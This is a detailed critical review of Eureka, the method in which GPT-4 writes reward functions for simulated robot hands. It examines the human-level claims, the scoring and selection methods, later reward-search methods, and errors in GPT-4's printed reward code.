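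The first stage of the curriculum also had precedents. OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of training environments, already included tasks in which a simulated Shadow Hand moves a pen to a random target. In the hardest version, the pen has to match both a position and an orientation, and only its state at the end of the episode counts. The pen often gets stuck between the fingers. Charlesworth and Montana tightened the position tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 and found that no existing method they tried succeeded more than about 15% of the time, while their planner reached about 83%. Eureka's first stage is easier because it requires only an orientation and moves on as soon as the pen reaches it.

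A physical robot hand had spun a pen by 2006, when Ishihara, Namiki and colleagues used one whose fingers could move 180 degrees in a tenth of a second (*Dynamic Pen Spinning Using a High-speed Multifingered Hand with High-speed Tactile Sensor*). Pen spinning has since become a fairly common test in simulation. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) includes it as one of eight types of task, alongside spinning plates and tightening nuts.

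### "As well as a human can"

NVIDIA announced Eureka in October 2023, on the day the paper came out, and claimed that it had taught a robotic hand to do rapid pen-spinning tricks "for the first time as well as a human can". Judging from NVIDIA's demonstration video, Popular Science went further in *Watch what happens when AI teaches a robot ‘hand’ to twirl a pen*, writing that the tricks appeared "to rival, if not beat, extremely dextrous humans".

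The paper doesn't measure how well a person spins a pen. Its score is the number of times the simulated pen passes through the waypoints, and nobody has a human score on that scale. The phrase "human-level" in the paper's title means that policies trained on GPT-4's rewards did as well as policies trained on rewards that people wrote. It doesn't describe how either set of policies compares with a human hand.

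It also isn't clear what level of human skill the announcement refers to. Charlesworth and Montana say that most people struggle to spin a pen this way. Someone who drops it on the first turn would be easy to beat, but a hobbyist with years of practice can link different tricks together, while each Eureka policy repeats one pattern. A fair test would compare the policy with practised spinners on a single trick, counting turns per second and turns before a drop.

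Even then, the simulated hand would have a large advantage over a person. In the standard Shadow Hand task, the policy receives 211 numbers at every step, including the object's exact position and rotation speed, and the pen version presumably does the same. A person has to judge these by sight and touch, with a real pen that may be slippery or unevenly weighted. Such differences matter for robots too, and *Lessons from Learning to Spin “Pens”* (2024) reports that direct transfer from simulation to a physical hand does not work for this task.

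## Benchmark comparisons with reward code written by people

Ma and colleagues compared rewards written by a language model with human-written ones on 29 benchmark tasks, but not on pen spinning. The researchers who built each task had supplied a shaped reward for it. Nine of the tasks come from Isaac Gym and include cube tasks for the Shadow Hand and the Allegro Hand, as well as legged robots, a quadcopter, a robot arm that opens a cabinet and two balancing problems. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands, a 2022 benchmark in which two Shadow Hands throw, catch, lift, pour and open things. In 18 of these, the policy chooses 52 numbers at every step.

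People also wrote the success score for every task, and some of the two-handed ones are crude. The kettle task is described as pouring water into a bucket, but a policy passes once the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. In PushBlock, moving only the left block to its goal earns half marks, while moving only the right one earns nothing. The same checks apply to policies trained with human-written and model-written rewards, so they don't obviously favour either.

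### The human-normalised score

For each final reward, Ma and colleagues train five policies, take the best of ten checkpoints from each, and average the results. The Isaac tasks have scores in different units, such as time upright, speed or successes in a row. To combine them, Ma and colleagues use a human-normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

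Here "sparse" means the result of training directly on the success score, with no shaped reward. A method that does no better than this scores 0. A method that matches the human reward scores 1, provided the human reward beats the sparse result.

In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with newer models. On the Shadow Hand cube task, the sparse reward produced 0.04 consecutive successes, the human reward 8.56, and Eureka's reward, written by GPT-4o, 12.27. The normalised score is (12.27 − 0.04) / (8.56 − 0.04), or about 1.44, which means that Eureka's gain over the sparse reward was 44% larger than the human reward's. On the cabinet task, the success rates were 0.04 with the sparse reward, 0.11 with the human reward and 0.52 with Eureka's, for a normalised score of 6.9. The policy trained with Eureka's reward opened the cabinet only about half the time, so the high score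 mostly reflects how poorly the human reward worked.

Because of outliers like this, Ma and colleagues limit each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks. Their reported gain of 52% corresponds to an average clipped score of about 1.52. Eight tasks at the cap and 21 at 0.96, slightly worse than the human reward, would give the same average, so the 52% gain doesn't show that a typical task improved by half. The lower limit also hides how far Eureka fell short on any task where it did worse than the sparse reward.

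Eureka's gain over the human rewards on the two-handed tasks appears smaller when measured by plain success rate. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) reports an average success rate of 0.59 for its method over the 20 tasks, which it describes as 4% higher than Eureka and 13% higher than the human rewards. If those are relative differences, Eureka averaged about 0.57 and the human rewards about 0.52, a relative gain of about 9%. If they are percentage points, the averages were 0.55 and 0.46, a relative gain of about 20%.

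### Wins and ties

According to the abstract of the Eureka paper, its rewards outperform human experts on 83% of the tasks. The results section has the weaker claim that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par to human level" on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the abstract's figure includes ties.

At least three of the 24 tasks are probably ties. CartPole and BallBalance score how long the policy keeps something balanced, so no policy can beat one that lasts until time runs out. In TwoCatchUnderarm, two hands must throw objects to each other at the same time, and Sarukkai and colleagues found that neither Eureka's reward nor the human-written one led to any success. If all three are ties, Eureka won outright on at most 21 of the 29 tasks, or 72%.

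Gao and colleagues independently tested Eureka on seven of the nine Isaac tasks, using 80 candidates per task where Ma and colleagues had used up to 400. With GPT-4o writing the rewards, Eureka beat the human reward on five tasks, including both robot-hand tasks. It scored lower on Ant, a four-legged running robot (5.77 against 6.75), and on the humanoid (5.44 against 5.89), though the humanoid gap is within the spread between runs. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's average normalised score was 0.63, well below human level, but it still beat the human reward on both hand tasks. Eureka's result across all the Isaac tasks therefore depends on the language model and the number of candidates, while its result for single hands looks more robust.

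### One published reward against the best of 400

For each task, GPT-4's reward was the highest scoring of up to 400 candidates, judged by the same success score used in the final comparison. The human reward was a single program from the benchmark. The people who wrote it had presumably tried several versions, but they had many tasks to get working and no particular reason to maximize the success rate on each.

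Selecting the best of this many candidates can make a reward author appear to outperform the expert on nearly every task, even if 99% of its candidates lose to the human reward. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of beating the human reward, the chance that at least one does is about 15% with 16 candidates, 55% with 80, and 98% with 400.

Eureka's published results depend on a long search in which GPT-4 revised the best candidate after each round, so the candidates were not independent. According to Sarukkai and colleagues, Eureka had to try 48 candidates, or three full rounds, before its average on the two-handed tasks matched that of the human rewards. Ma and colleagues also report that GPT-4's early rewards were worse than the human ones. The comparison supports the claim that GPT-4 inside a search program beats the published rewards, but not that GPT-4 writes better reward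 code than an expert when each gets one attempt.

A fairer test would also search for improvements to the human reward, for instance by having a program try 400 variations of its weights. Ma and colleagues did something close to this on several two-handed tasks when they replaced GPT-4's first-round output with the human reward and let Eureka improve it. The improved reward beat both the original human reward and Eureka's own reward on every task they tried. The published human rewards therefore had room for improvement, and some of Eureka's advantage may come from the search itself. Because GPT-4 still wrote the revisions, the experiment can't show how much a search without a language model would have improved the human rewards.

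The human rewards had one advantage because people had tuned the PPO settings to suit them. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is why learning on Eureka's rewards progressed less smoothly. The tuning probably handicaps the winning reward less than an average candidate, because the search picks rewards that train well under those settings. On balance, the set-up seems to favour Eureka.

Gao and colleagues split ten of the two-handed tasks into those where the human reward worked well and those where it didn't. In the first group, Eureka with GPT-4o-mini reached less than half the human success rate on three tasks (putting an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks), even with 512 candidates per task. In the second group, which includes the kettle and a door, all the language-model methods did well. This suggests that a good part of the average gain comes from tasks with weak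 human rewards.

Ma and colleagues also report 95% confidence intervals from 100 training runs, five on each two-handed task, and conclude that Eureka's improvement is statistically significant. The intervals account for randomness in training on a finished reward but not in the search for that reward, so repeating the search could produce a reward whose results fall outside them.

### Memorised rewards

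GPT-4 might have done well because its training data included the benchmarks' reward code. Ma and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because GPT-4's knowledge ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out at about that time or later. The argument is strong for the two-handed tasks, which date from 2022, but weaker for the Isaac tasks, several of which are new versions of old problems. OpenAI described a reward for turning a block in a robot hand in 2018, and people had been writing rewards for running humanoids for years before that, so GPT-4 could have learned how such rewards are usually written without having been trained on the benchmark's own code.

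It is fair for GPT-4 to use the usual recipe, since a human engineer would too, but copying the benchmark's own reward would be cheating. Ma and colleagues have some evidence against copying on the Isaac tasks. Most of the correlations between GPT-4's rewards and the human ones were weak, and a few were negative even though GPT-4's reward performed much better. A copied reward with slightly different weights would normally correlate strongly with the original.

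The cut-off argument doesn't carry over to later studies. They use models released between 2024 and 2026, by which time both benchmarks were public, along with many of Eureka's own winning rewards. Gao and colleagues recognise the problem and invented two new tasks for the Ant robot. In one, it has to lie on its back with its feet in the air, and in the other it has to run to a checkpoint and return. They used GPT-4o-mini throughout:

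| Task | Sparse reward | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on its back | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Run out and return | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

A language model can therefore write a useful reward for a goal that it has probably never seen paired with reward code. But Ant is a very familiar robot, and neither task involves a hand or has a human-written reward for comparison. These results make it less plausible that the method in general works purely by copying, but they are weak evidence about the hand benchmarks.

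Renaming the variables in a hand task, so that the code no longer resembles the public version, would test more directly whether the language model relies on memory of that code. The closest experiment, by Ma and colleagues, used a humanoid in another simulator, where reward code must select quantities by position from a list of 376 numbers. Their method, Eureka, reached a speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official reward. This rules out dependence on Isaac Gym's variable names, but the model could still have remembered the task, because this humanoid and its reward had been public since 2016.

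### Asking the language model for less

Later researchers have mostly kept Eureka's plan and tried to make the search more efficient. Sarukkai and colleagues also changed the language model's job. In their method, ProgressCounts, GPT-4-Turbo writes a short progress function instead of a reward. The function returns one or two numbers describing how far along the task is, and whether each should go up or down. For swinging a two-handled cup, one number could track the grip on the handles and the other the cup's rotation.

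An ordinary program then divides the range of progress into about 1,000 bins and counts how often the learner visits each one. The training reward is

$$r = r_{\text{success}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $r_{\text{success}}$ is the benchmark's sparse reward, $c$ is the number of visits to the current bin, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The first visit to a bin pays ten times as much as the hundredth, so the learner keeps looking for stages of the task that it has rarely reached. The bins are finer for the later part of a task, which draws more exploration towards the goal.

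Sarukkai and colleagues' method trains four candidates per task for 100 million simulation steps each, whereas one Eureka search trains 80 candidates. It matched or beat Eureka on 13 of the 20 two-handed tasks and the human-written reward on 17. Its success rate averaged 0.59, but it was 0.9 or higher on nine tasks and below 0.1 on six, including the one in which each hand must turn an object to a target orientation (0.03). For TwoCatchUnderarm, they also trained four candidates for two billion steps each, and the best one succeeded 55% of the time.

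GPT-4-Turbo seems to have been better at naming the relevant quantities than at choosing numbers. When it had to set the bins itself for the cup task, it misjudged the range of several variables, and the success rate fell from 0.97 to zero. It also relied on a library the researchers provided, which had three functions for measuring distances and rotations. Without the library, it added an irrelevant velocity to the progress function for a catching task, and the policy learned nothing.

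In a control experiment in the same paper, Sarukkai and colleagues replaced the progress bins with SimHash, a generic way of grouping similar states without knowledge of the task. The average success rate dropped to 0.34, but it was still above 0.75 on seven of the 20 tasks and reached 1.00 on the scissors task. These results come from single training runs. Still, the sparse reward and a generic bonus for novelty were enough for about a third of the benchmark, with no shaped reward from either a person or a language model, so success on those tasks is weak evidence of skill in reward design.

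### Keeping more of the search history

Eureka keeps only the best candidate after each round, and later methods are designed to reuse more of what the search has found. According to *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *R\** (Li and colleagues, 2025) recombines pieces of different reward programs and then tunes their parameters using preferences.

RF-Agent, the method of Gao and colleagues, stores every candidate in a tree. Each branch is a line of revisions, and the program decides which branch to extend by computing a score for each:

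$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

$Q$ reflects the success scores of that reward and its descendants, and $N$ is the number of visits to the branch, so the square root favours branches visited less often. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's rating of how well the reward fits how an expert would do the task. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.4 and shrinks to zero, so by the end only measured success counts. To extend a branch, the program prompts the language model for one of five kinds of revision, such as changing the weights, borrowing components from other high-scoring rewards, or writing something unlike anything tried so far.

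On four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards, RF-Agent took about 9 hours per Isaac task to train policies with 80 candidate reward functions, and about 40 hours per two-handed task to train them with 512. The language model's prompts and output cost 32 cents for one Ant search, compared with 18 cents for Eureka, so almost all the expense is in training policies.

MLREF, a method by Liu and colleagues, keeps a pool of named reward components instead of whole reward programs. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite components one at a time. The reward is a weighted sum of components from the pool. MLREF sets the weights by combining the language model's suggestions with a measure of how closely each component correlated with success in earlier training. If all the new versions do clearly worse than the best result so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool. The search runs three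 times, with nine rounds of three candidates each, for 81 training runs in total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, writes the rewards.

### Better searches or better models

Both papers report successes in a row on the two single-hand cube tasks:

| Reward | Reward author | Allegro Hand | Shadow Hand | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | People | 0.03 | 0.04 | Gao and colleagues |
| Human | People | 11.41 | 8.56 | Gao and colleagues |
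| Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 13.87 | 10.81 | Gao and colleagues |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 22.52 | 13.13 | Gao and colleagues |
| Eureka | GPT-4o | 22.55 | 12.27 | Gao and colleagues |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 24.04 | 14.09 | Gao and colleagues |
| Eureka | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.48 | 17.11 | Liu and colleagues |
| RF-Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.41 | 16.53 | Liu and colleagues |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.89 | 11.75 | Liu and colleagues |

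With GPT-4o-mini, the tree search made a big difference on the Allegro Hand. With GPT-4o it made almost none there, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash plain Eureka had the highest score on the Shadow Hand. The search may help less when a stronger language model writes the rewards. The last three rows aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because Liu and colleagues trained their final policies for 20,000 epochs (rounds of experience and updating), while Gao and colleagues used each environment's default length. Some of the apparent progress between models may be due to longer training.

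MLREF's low Shadow Hand score has a standard deviation of 9.69 over five runs, which would fit, for example, three runs near 20 and two that learned almost nothing.

Liu and colleagues claim a 25.2% lead over the best earlier method on the seven Isaac tasks, which they label "locomotion" although two are hand tasks and one is the cabinet. The lead comes almost entirely from the cabinet task. They normalise with the human and sparse scores from Gao and colleagues, which turns MLREF's success rate of 0.997 on that task into a score of 13.7. Without the cabinet, the averages are about 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. The order is the same if the cabinet score is included but clipped at 3, as Ma and colleagues would have done. Either way, Eureka, the 2023 search method, scores higher than both of its successors when all three use the same 2026 model.

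The two-handed results are similarly close. This table adds the ProgressCounts scores from Sarukkai and colleagues for the same ten tasks:

| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF | ProgressCounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Stack | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Bottle Cap | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Catch Abreast | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Catch Underarm | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Door Close Outward | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
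| Grasp and Place | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Kettle | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Lift Underarm | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Over | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Swing Cup | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 | 0.715 |

Of the three methods that Liu and colleagues tested, MLREF has the best average, but Eureka has the best score on five tasks, RF-Agent on three and MLREF on two. On several tasks, some training runs learned the skill and others didn't, so the averages are noisy. The published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference between MLREF's and Eureka's averages, nearly as large as the difference itself. ProgressCounts did about as well with a 2024 model and four candidates per task. Liu and colleagues didn't test it, and its training set-up differed, so the last column is only a rough guide.

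The choice of model can matter far more than these differences between searches. When Liu and colleagues ran MLREF with GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its success rate on Bottle Cap fell from 0.99 to 0.04.

### Where the success score comes in

ProgressCounts, RF-Agent and MLREF all need a human-written success score, and ProgressCounts and MLREF use it for more than selecting the best candidate. ProgressCounts gives the score directly to the learner as reward during training. MLREF uses it to decide which reward components to keep, when to return to an earlier pool of components, and how to weight each one.

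RF-Agent's prompt also suggests that the language model write its own success bonus. The model isn't given the official success check, so it has to set a tolerance without it. In a printed reward for Catch Abreast, it gave the bonus within 0.1 of the goal, while the official tolerance is 0.03. One revision tightened the bonus threshold to 0.05.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes the rewards and chooses between them by scoring videos of the trained policies, rather than by using a programmed score. The official success check is used only for the final evaluation. Each search trains 20 or 40 candidates. The paper's 16 tasks cover tabletop manipulation and whole-body humanoid control, so it has no scores on the hand benchmarks to compare with the others.

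## Ablations and a calculation of the printed reward code

Ma and colleagues ran ablations, which repeat an experiment with one part removed or replaced, to find out how much different parts of Eureka contribute to its scores. They also printed several of GPT-4's reward programs in full, so readers can work out which behaviour the programs reward. The ablations suggest that GPT-4's revisions helped. But the learner did well even though the printed programs contain mistakes that should have misled it.

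### Removing or replacing one part

In one ablation, Ma and colleagues cut the reward reflection down to the success score, so GPT-4 received this score at regular points in training but no record of how the reward's components had changed. Averaged over the nine Isaac tasks, the normalised score fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger on tasks with more state variables. The Shadow Hand has the most of the nine, so the component values were probably useful there.

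The size of the loss is hard to interpret. For this ablation only, Ma and colleagues averaged the five independent searches on each task instead of taking the best one. The average is a better guide to GPT-4's usual behaviour, but Eureka's other scores come from the best search, and that search may have lost less in the ablation. One task could also account for much of the fall. The paper mentions capping each task's score at 3 only for the average in its abstract, so the scores here may be uncapped, and one of the printed cabinet rewards has a normalised score of 11.98. If the cabinet scored 12 and the other eight tasks 1.5 each, a drop from 12 to about 5 on the cabinet alone would lower the average by 28.6%. Ma and colleagues report, however, that the effect was generally negative across tasks, so the cabinet can't explain all of it.

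None of the ablations removes the advice on how to read the numbers, such as the rule about components whose values barely change. Advice in a prompt can greatly affect a search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, a program that uses language models to improve code over many generations, on packing circles into a square. It matched its developers' published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Eureka's advice is more general than those hints and may matter less, but its effect is unknown.

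Another ablation tested whether GPT-4 needs to revise its rewards. It compared two rounds of 16 candidates with 32 first attempts, so both versions used the same number of training runs. The first attempts did worse on both benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary search is "indispensable". That is a strong word for a test that covers two of the five rounds. Comparing 80 first attempts with a full search would be more informative, because independent attempts might catch up as their number grows.

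Results from other fields give some reason to expect this. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each. The first method, which samples programs independently and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the language model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of their scores, did so on six. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) also reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens, the units of text that language-model providers charge for.

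Neither paper's finding comes from reward design, where generating text takes little compute compared with a training run, so counting candidates, as Ma and colleagues did, is the fairer comparison. Still, the success of the method that shows random earlier programs raises the question of whether GPT-4, in Eureka, benefits from seeing the best earlier reward together with its reflection or only needs to see some earlier reward that worked. The ablation can't answer this.

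Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, lowered the scores, but Eureka still matched or beat the human-written reward on most Isaac tasks. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reports that a model's general ability and its effectiveness at proposing changes within a search are distinct skills. GPT-3.5 could therefore be far behind GPT-4 in general but only slightly behind it at revising reward code, so the result might not mean that the search matters more than the model.

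### Starting from human code

Ma and colleagues printed two of the revisions that GPT-4 made when the search started from a human-written reward. On Kettle, one round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. On CatchUnderarm, in which one hand throws an object to the other, the rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. The calculations from printed code in this section are this reference's own and do not appear in the paper.

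The human reward for Kettle is

$$r = 1 + u - h_{\text{right}} - h_{\text{left}}$$

where each $h$ is the sum of the distances from one hand's five fingertips to its handle. The pouring term $u$ is 0 until both sums are below 0.7, and then becomes $0.5 - 2x$, where $x$ is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle.

If $x$ is more than 0.25, this formula discourages bringing both hands close enough to hold on, because the pouring term is negative once they are. At $x = 0.4$ the penalty is 0.3. The training log fits this explanation. The right hand's sum averaged 0.41, well inside the limit, while the left hand's averaged 0.88, just outside it. The pouring term stayed close to zero throughout.

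GPT-4 changed the pouring term to $1 - 2x$ and multiplied it by 5, so at $x = 0.4$ the hands now gain 1 by getting close enough. It also made the finger distances count for much less. In the accompanying text, GPT-4 wrote that the pouring term was small and the success rate near zero, and proposed increasing the term's value. The text didn't mention the trap, but the revision made it easier to avoid, because the pouring term is now negative only when $x$ is more than 0.5.

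On CatchUnderarm, GPT-4's plan and its code disagree. With $p$ for the object's distance from its target and $\theta$ for the error in its orientation, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{human}} = e^{-10p - 0.2\theta} \qquad r_{\text{GPT-4}} = e^{-12.5p - 0.1\theta}$$

GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance component alone. Its code instead halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. The mistake probably helped, because the success check for this task tests only the distance. In the human reward's log, the rotation error stayed at about 2.2 radians, the average for an object in a random orientation, so the learner had made no progress on rotation.

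The gain may also be smaller than it looks. The human reward's 0.33 matches the peak success rate in the logged run, which had dropped to 0.03 by the last snapshot. GPT-4's reward was the best of a batch of candidates.

Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers know which quantities matter but are less skilled at building rewards from them. Both examples are consistent with this, because GPT-4 kept the human's variables and changed only the formula. But the CatchUnderarm revision amounts to changing two numbers, and a simple program that tried different weights could have found it without a language model.

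### Quaternions

To check GPT-4's Shadow Hand rewards, it helps to know how simulators represent orientation. They generally use a unit quaternion, a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a rotation by an angle $\alpha$ about an axis $(u_x, u_y, u_z)$, the quaternion is

$$q = \left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha}{2},\; u_x \sin\tfrac{\alpha}{2},\; u_y \sin\tfrac{\alpha}{2},\; u_z \sin\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)$$

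Turning the object through one more full circle leaves it in the same orientation but adds 180 degrees to $\alpha/2$, which reverses the sign of all four numbers in $q$. So $q$ and $-q$ represent the same orientation.

One way to compare the cube's quaternion with the target's is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. This gives the dot product $d$, which lies between −1 and 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two orientations, then

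$$|d| = \cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}$$

The cube matches its target exactly at both $d = 1$ and $d = -1$, and is half a turn away at $d = 0$. A correct reward therefore has to ignore the sign of $d$. The human reward for CatchUnderarm does this by computing the angle.

### A reward that recognises only one sign

GPT-4's first printed reward for the Shadow Hand is

$$r = e^{-20\,|d-1|/2}$$

The reward is 1 at $d = 1$ but only about two billionths at $d = -1$, although the cube's orientation is the same in both cases. GPT-4 put the absolute value in the wrong place. Since $d$ is never more than 1, $|d-1|$ equals $1-d$, so the absolute value has no effect. Writing $1-|d|$ would have fixed the problem.

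How often $d$ is negative depends on how the simulator sets quaternion signs, which the printed code doesn't show. If both signs are equally common, the reward is almost zero for about half of all random targets when the hand turns the cube to them by the shortest route. If the simulator also updates the quaternion smoothly as the cube turns, the formula gives a higher reward for reaching these targets by the longer route. For a target 60 degrees away with the wrong sign, the reward would be highest after a turn of 300 degrees in the opposite direction.

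Even with the right sign, the reward is also very narrow. At 126 degrees, the average distance to a random target, it is about 0.004. It exceeds 0.1 only within about 79 degrees of the target, and only 13% of random targets are that close. By contrast, the rotation term that Handa and colleagues wrote for their cube task, $1/(\theta + 0.1)$, is 0.43 at 126 degrees and rises steadily as the angle shrinks. For most targets, GPT-4's formula gives the learner little more guidance than a sparse reward.

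### A speed penalty that spares high speeds

For the next version, GPT-4 kept this formula and subtracted what its output describes as "a penalty for large angular velocities". With $\omega$ for the cube's rotation speed in radians per second, the penalty is

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)} \quad \text{when } \omega > 5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The exponent has the wrong sign for this purpose, so the penalty falls as the cube spins faster, from 0.90 at 5.01 radians per second to 0.37 at 5.1 and about 0.00005 at 6. A cube spinning at 20 radians per second gets almost no penalty. Subtracting $1 - e^{-10(\omega-5)}$ would have matched the description, because it rises from 0 at 5 radians per second towards 1 as the speed increases.

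The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, on one training run each, probably because the penalty hardly ever applied. At the end of the earlier run, the hand reached a target about every 49 steps. The benchmark runs at 60 steps a second, so if the cube turned 126 degrees each time, its average speed was about 2.7 radians per second, roughly half the threshold of 5. The speed probably went above 5 at times, but the penalty applies only in a narrow band just above that.

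The main text of the paper shows another version of the program, with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 5 and a factor of 5 instead of 10. Its penalty has the same fault, but this version corrects a different mistake. An earlier line added the distance between the cube and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. GPT-4 replaced it with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer.

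### A reward that disagrees with the human one

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had merely rewritten the human rewards. They collected every transition from a training run on a GPT-4 reward, calculated both the GPT-4 and human rewards for each one, and measured the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rewards rise and fall in proportion, and a negative correlation would mean that they tend to move in opposite directions. The average correlation was lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues infer that human rewards are further from optimal on these tasks, which leaves GPT-4 more room to improve on them. Some correlations were negative, which in their view shows that Eureka can discover reward design principles "that may run counter to human intuition".

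One of their examples is a Shadow Hand reward that has a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward but scored 1.45 times human level. It has the form

$$r = e^{-0.5\,\min(d,\,1-d)} \times f - c$$

where $f$ and $c$ depend on the fingertips. The exponential is the rotation factor. The table compares it with GPT-4's first reward and with the term from Handa and colleagues.

| Dot product $d$ | Angle to target | GPT-4's first reward | Rotation factor | Term from Handa and colleagues |
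|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.87 | 60° | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.007 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 180° | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.0000003 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
| −1 | 0° | 0.000000002 | 1.65 | 10.0 |

The rotation factor is the same for a cube that matches its target at $d = 1$ as for one that is half a turn away. If both signs of $d$ are equally common, the factor averages about 1.06 for a cube in a random orientation, slightly more than for a perfect match at $d = 1$. When $d$ is positive, the factor falls as the cube turns from 180 to 120 degrees away from the target, and 61% of random targets start in that range.

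The factor is more sensible than these numbers make it look, because it peaks at $d = 1$ and $d = -1$, which both represent the target orientation. If the quaternion changes smoothly, a learner that keeps turning the cube to increase the factor will reach the target, although sometimes by the longer rotation. GPT-4's first reward lacks this property because it is lowest at one of the two quaternions that represent the target. The property is probably accidental. According to a comment in the code, taking the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but this is false when $d$ is negative.

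The fingertip part has a clearer mistake. A fingertip at a distance $x$ of less than 10 centimetres from the centre of the cube contributes $e^{-10x}$ to $f$, which is about 0.55 at 6 centimetres. A fingertip further away contributes 1, the maximum. GPT-4's code also subtracts a penalty $c$ of 0.5 if any fingertip is beyond 10 centimetres. Moving one finger away therefore usually lowers the reward, but the penalty doesn't grow with the number of distant fingers. Once one finger is beyond the limit, moving the other four beyond it increases the reward.

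With all five fingertips 6 centimetres from the centre, the reward is at least 0.43 per step whatever the cube's orientation. It is 0.55 at $d = 1$ and 0.90 at $d = -1$. A large part of this reward is therefore for keeping the cube between the fingers, since dropping it ends the attempt.

### Why the learner still succeeded

In the training log for GPT-4's first reward, the average rotation reward rose from 0.03 to 0.31 over the first 300 rounds, though the hand was completing fewer than one target per attempt. The hand could seldom have collected a success bonus then, so GPT-4's formula probably taught it to hold the cube and bring it closer to the target.

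Over the rest of training, the rotation reward stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 while successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Multiplying the average reward by the length of an attempt gives a total of about 119 near the start of this period and 139 at the end. The final policy therefore had more than ten times as many successes, but its total reward under GPT-4's formula was only 17% higher, mostly because it held the cube for longer.

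Resetting the target after each success can explain why the average stayed flat. It can't explain why the hand became much faster at completing targets, because under this formula a quick success often lowers the learner's reward.

A success bonus would explain it, if Eureka used one. The environment checks the true angle between the cube and its target, so a bonus for passing the check would reward $d = 1$ and $d = -1$ equally and make up for GPT-4's sign error. A bonus as large as the 250 in the benchmark's human-written reward could easily outweigh the other flaws too. On their own task, Field and colleagues found that language-model rewards succeeded only when the model could scale a success bonus and a failure penalty, which makes it more plausible that a bonus played a major role here.

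Flawed code could win the search because Eureka ranks whole programs by the scores of the policies they train. A faulty line survives if it does little harm or if the rest of the program makes up for it. Nothing in the search checks whether a term does what GPT-4 intended. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a method that diagnoses why a reward failed and asks the language model for a specific repair. Its experiments are mostly on simple grid puzzles, and the method might not catch these mistakes, because a reward that trains a good policy doesn't look like a failure. Eureka's selection can't be the whole explanation, though. The winning program still had to train a hand that reached target after target, so something in the training signal must have favored the right behavior.

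The remaining explanation, from Ma and colleagues, is that GPT-4 found better ways to design rewards. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because errors also lower a correlation. Suppose the cube's orientation is random and the human reward is just the term from Handa and colleagues. GPT-4's first formula would then have a correlation of about 0.94 with the human reward if $d$ were always positive, and about 0.64 if both signs were equally common. A misplaced absolute value causes the entire drop. Harder tasks also tend to need longer reward programs, which leave more room for mistakes.

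Under the same assumptions, with both signs equally common, the rotation factor in the table correlates with the human term at about +0.3. The full reward's correlation of −0.26 is therefore probably due partly to the fingertip terms, which contain the most obvious error in the program. Calling that a new design principle would be premature without testing it.

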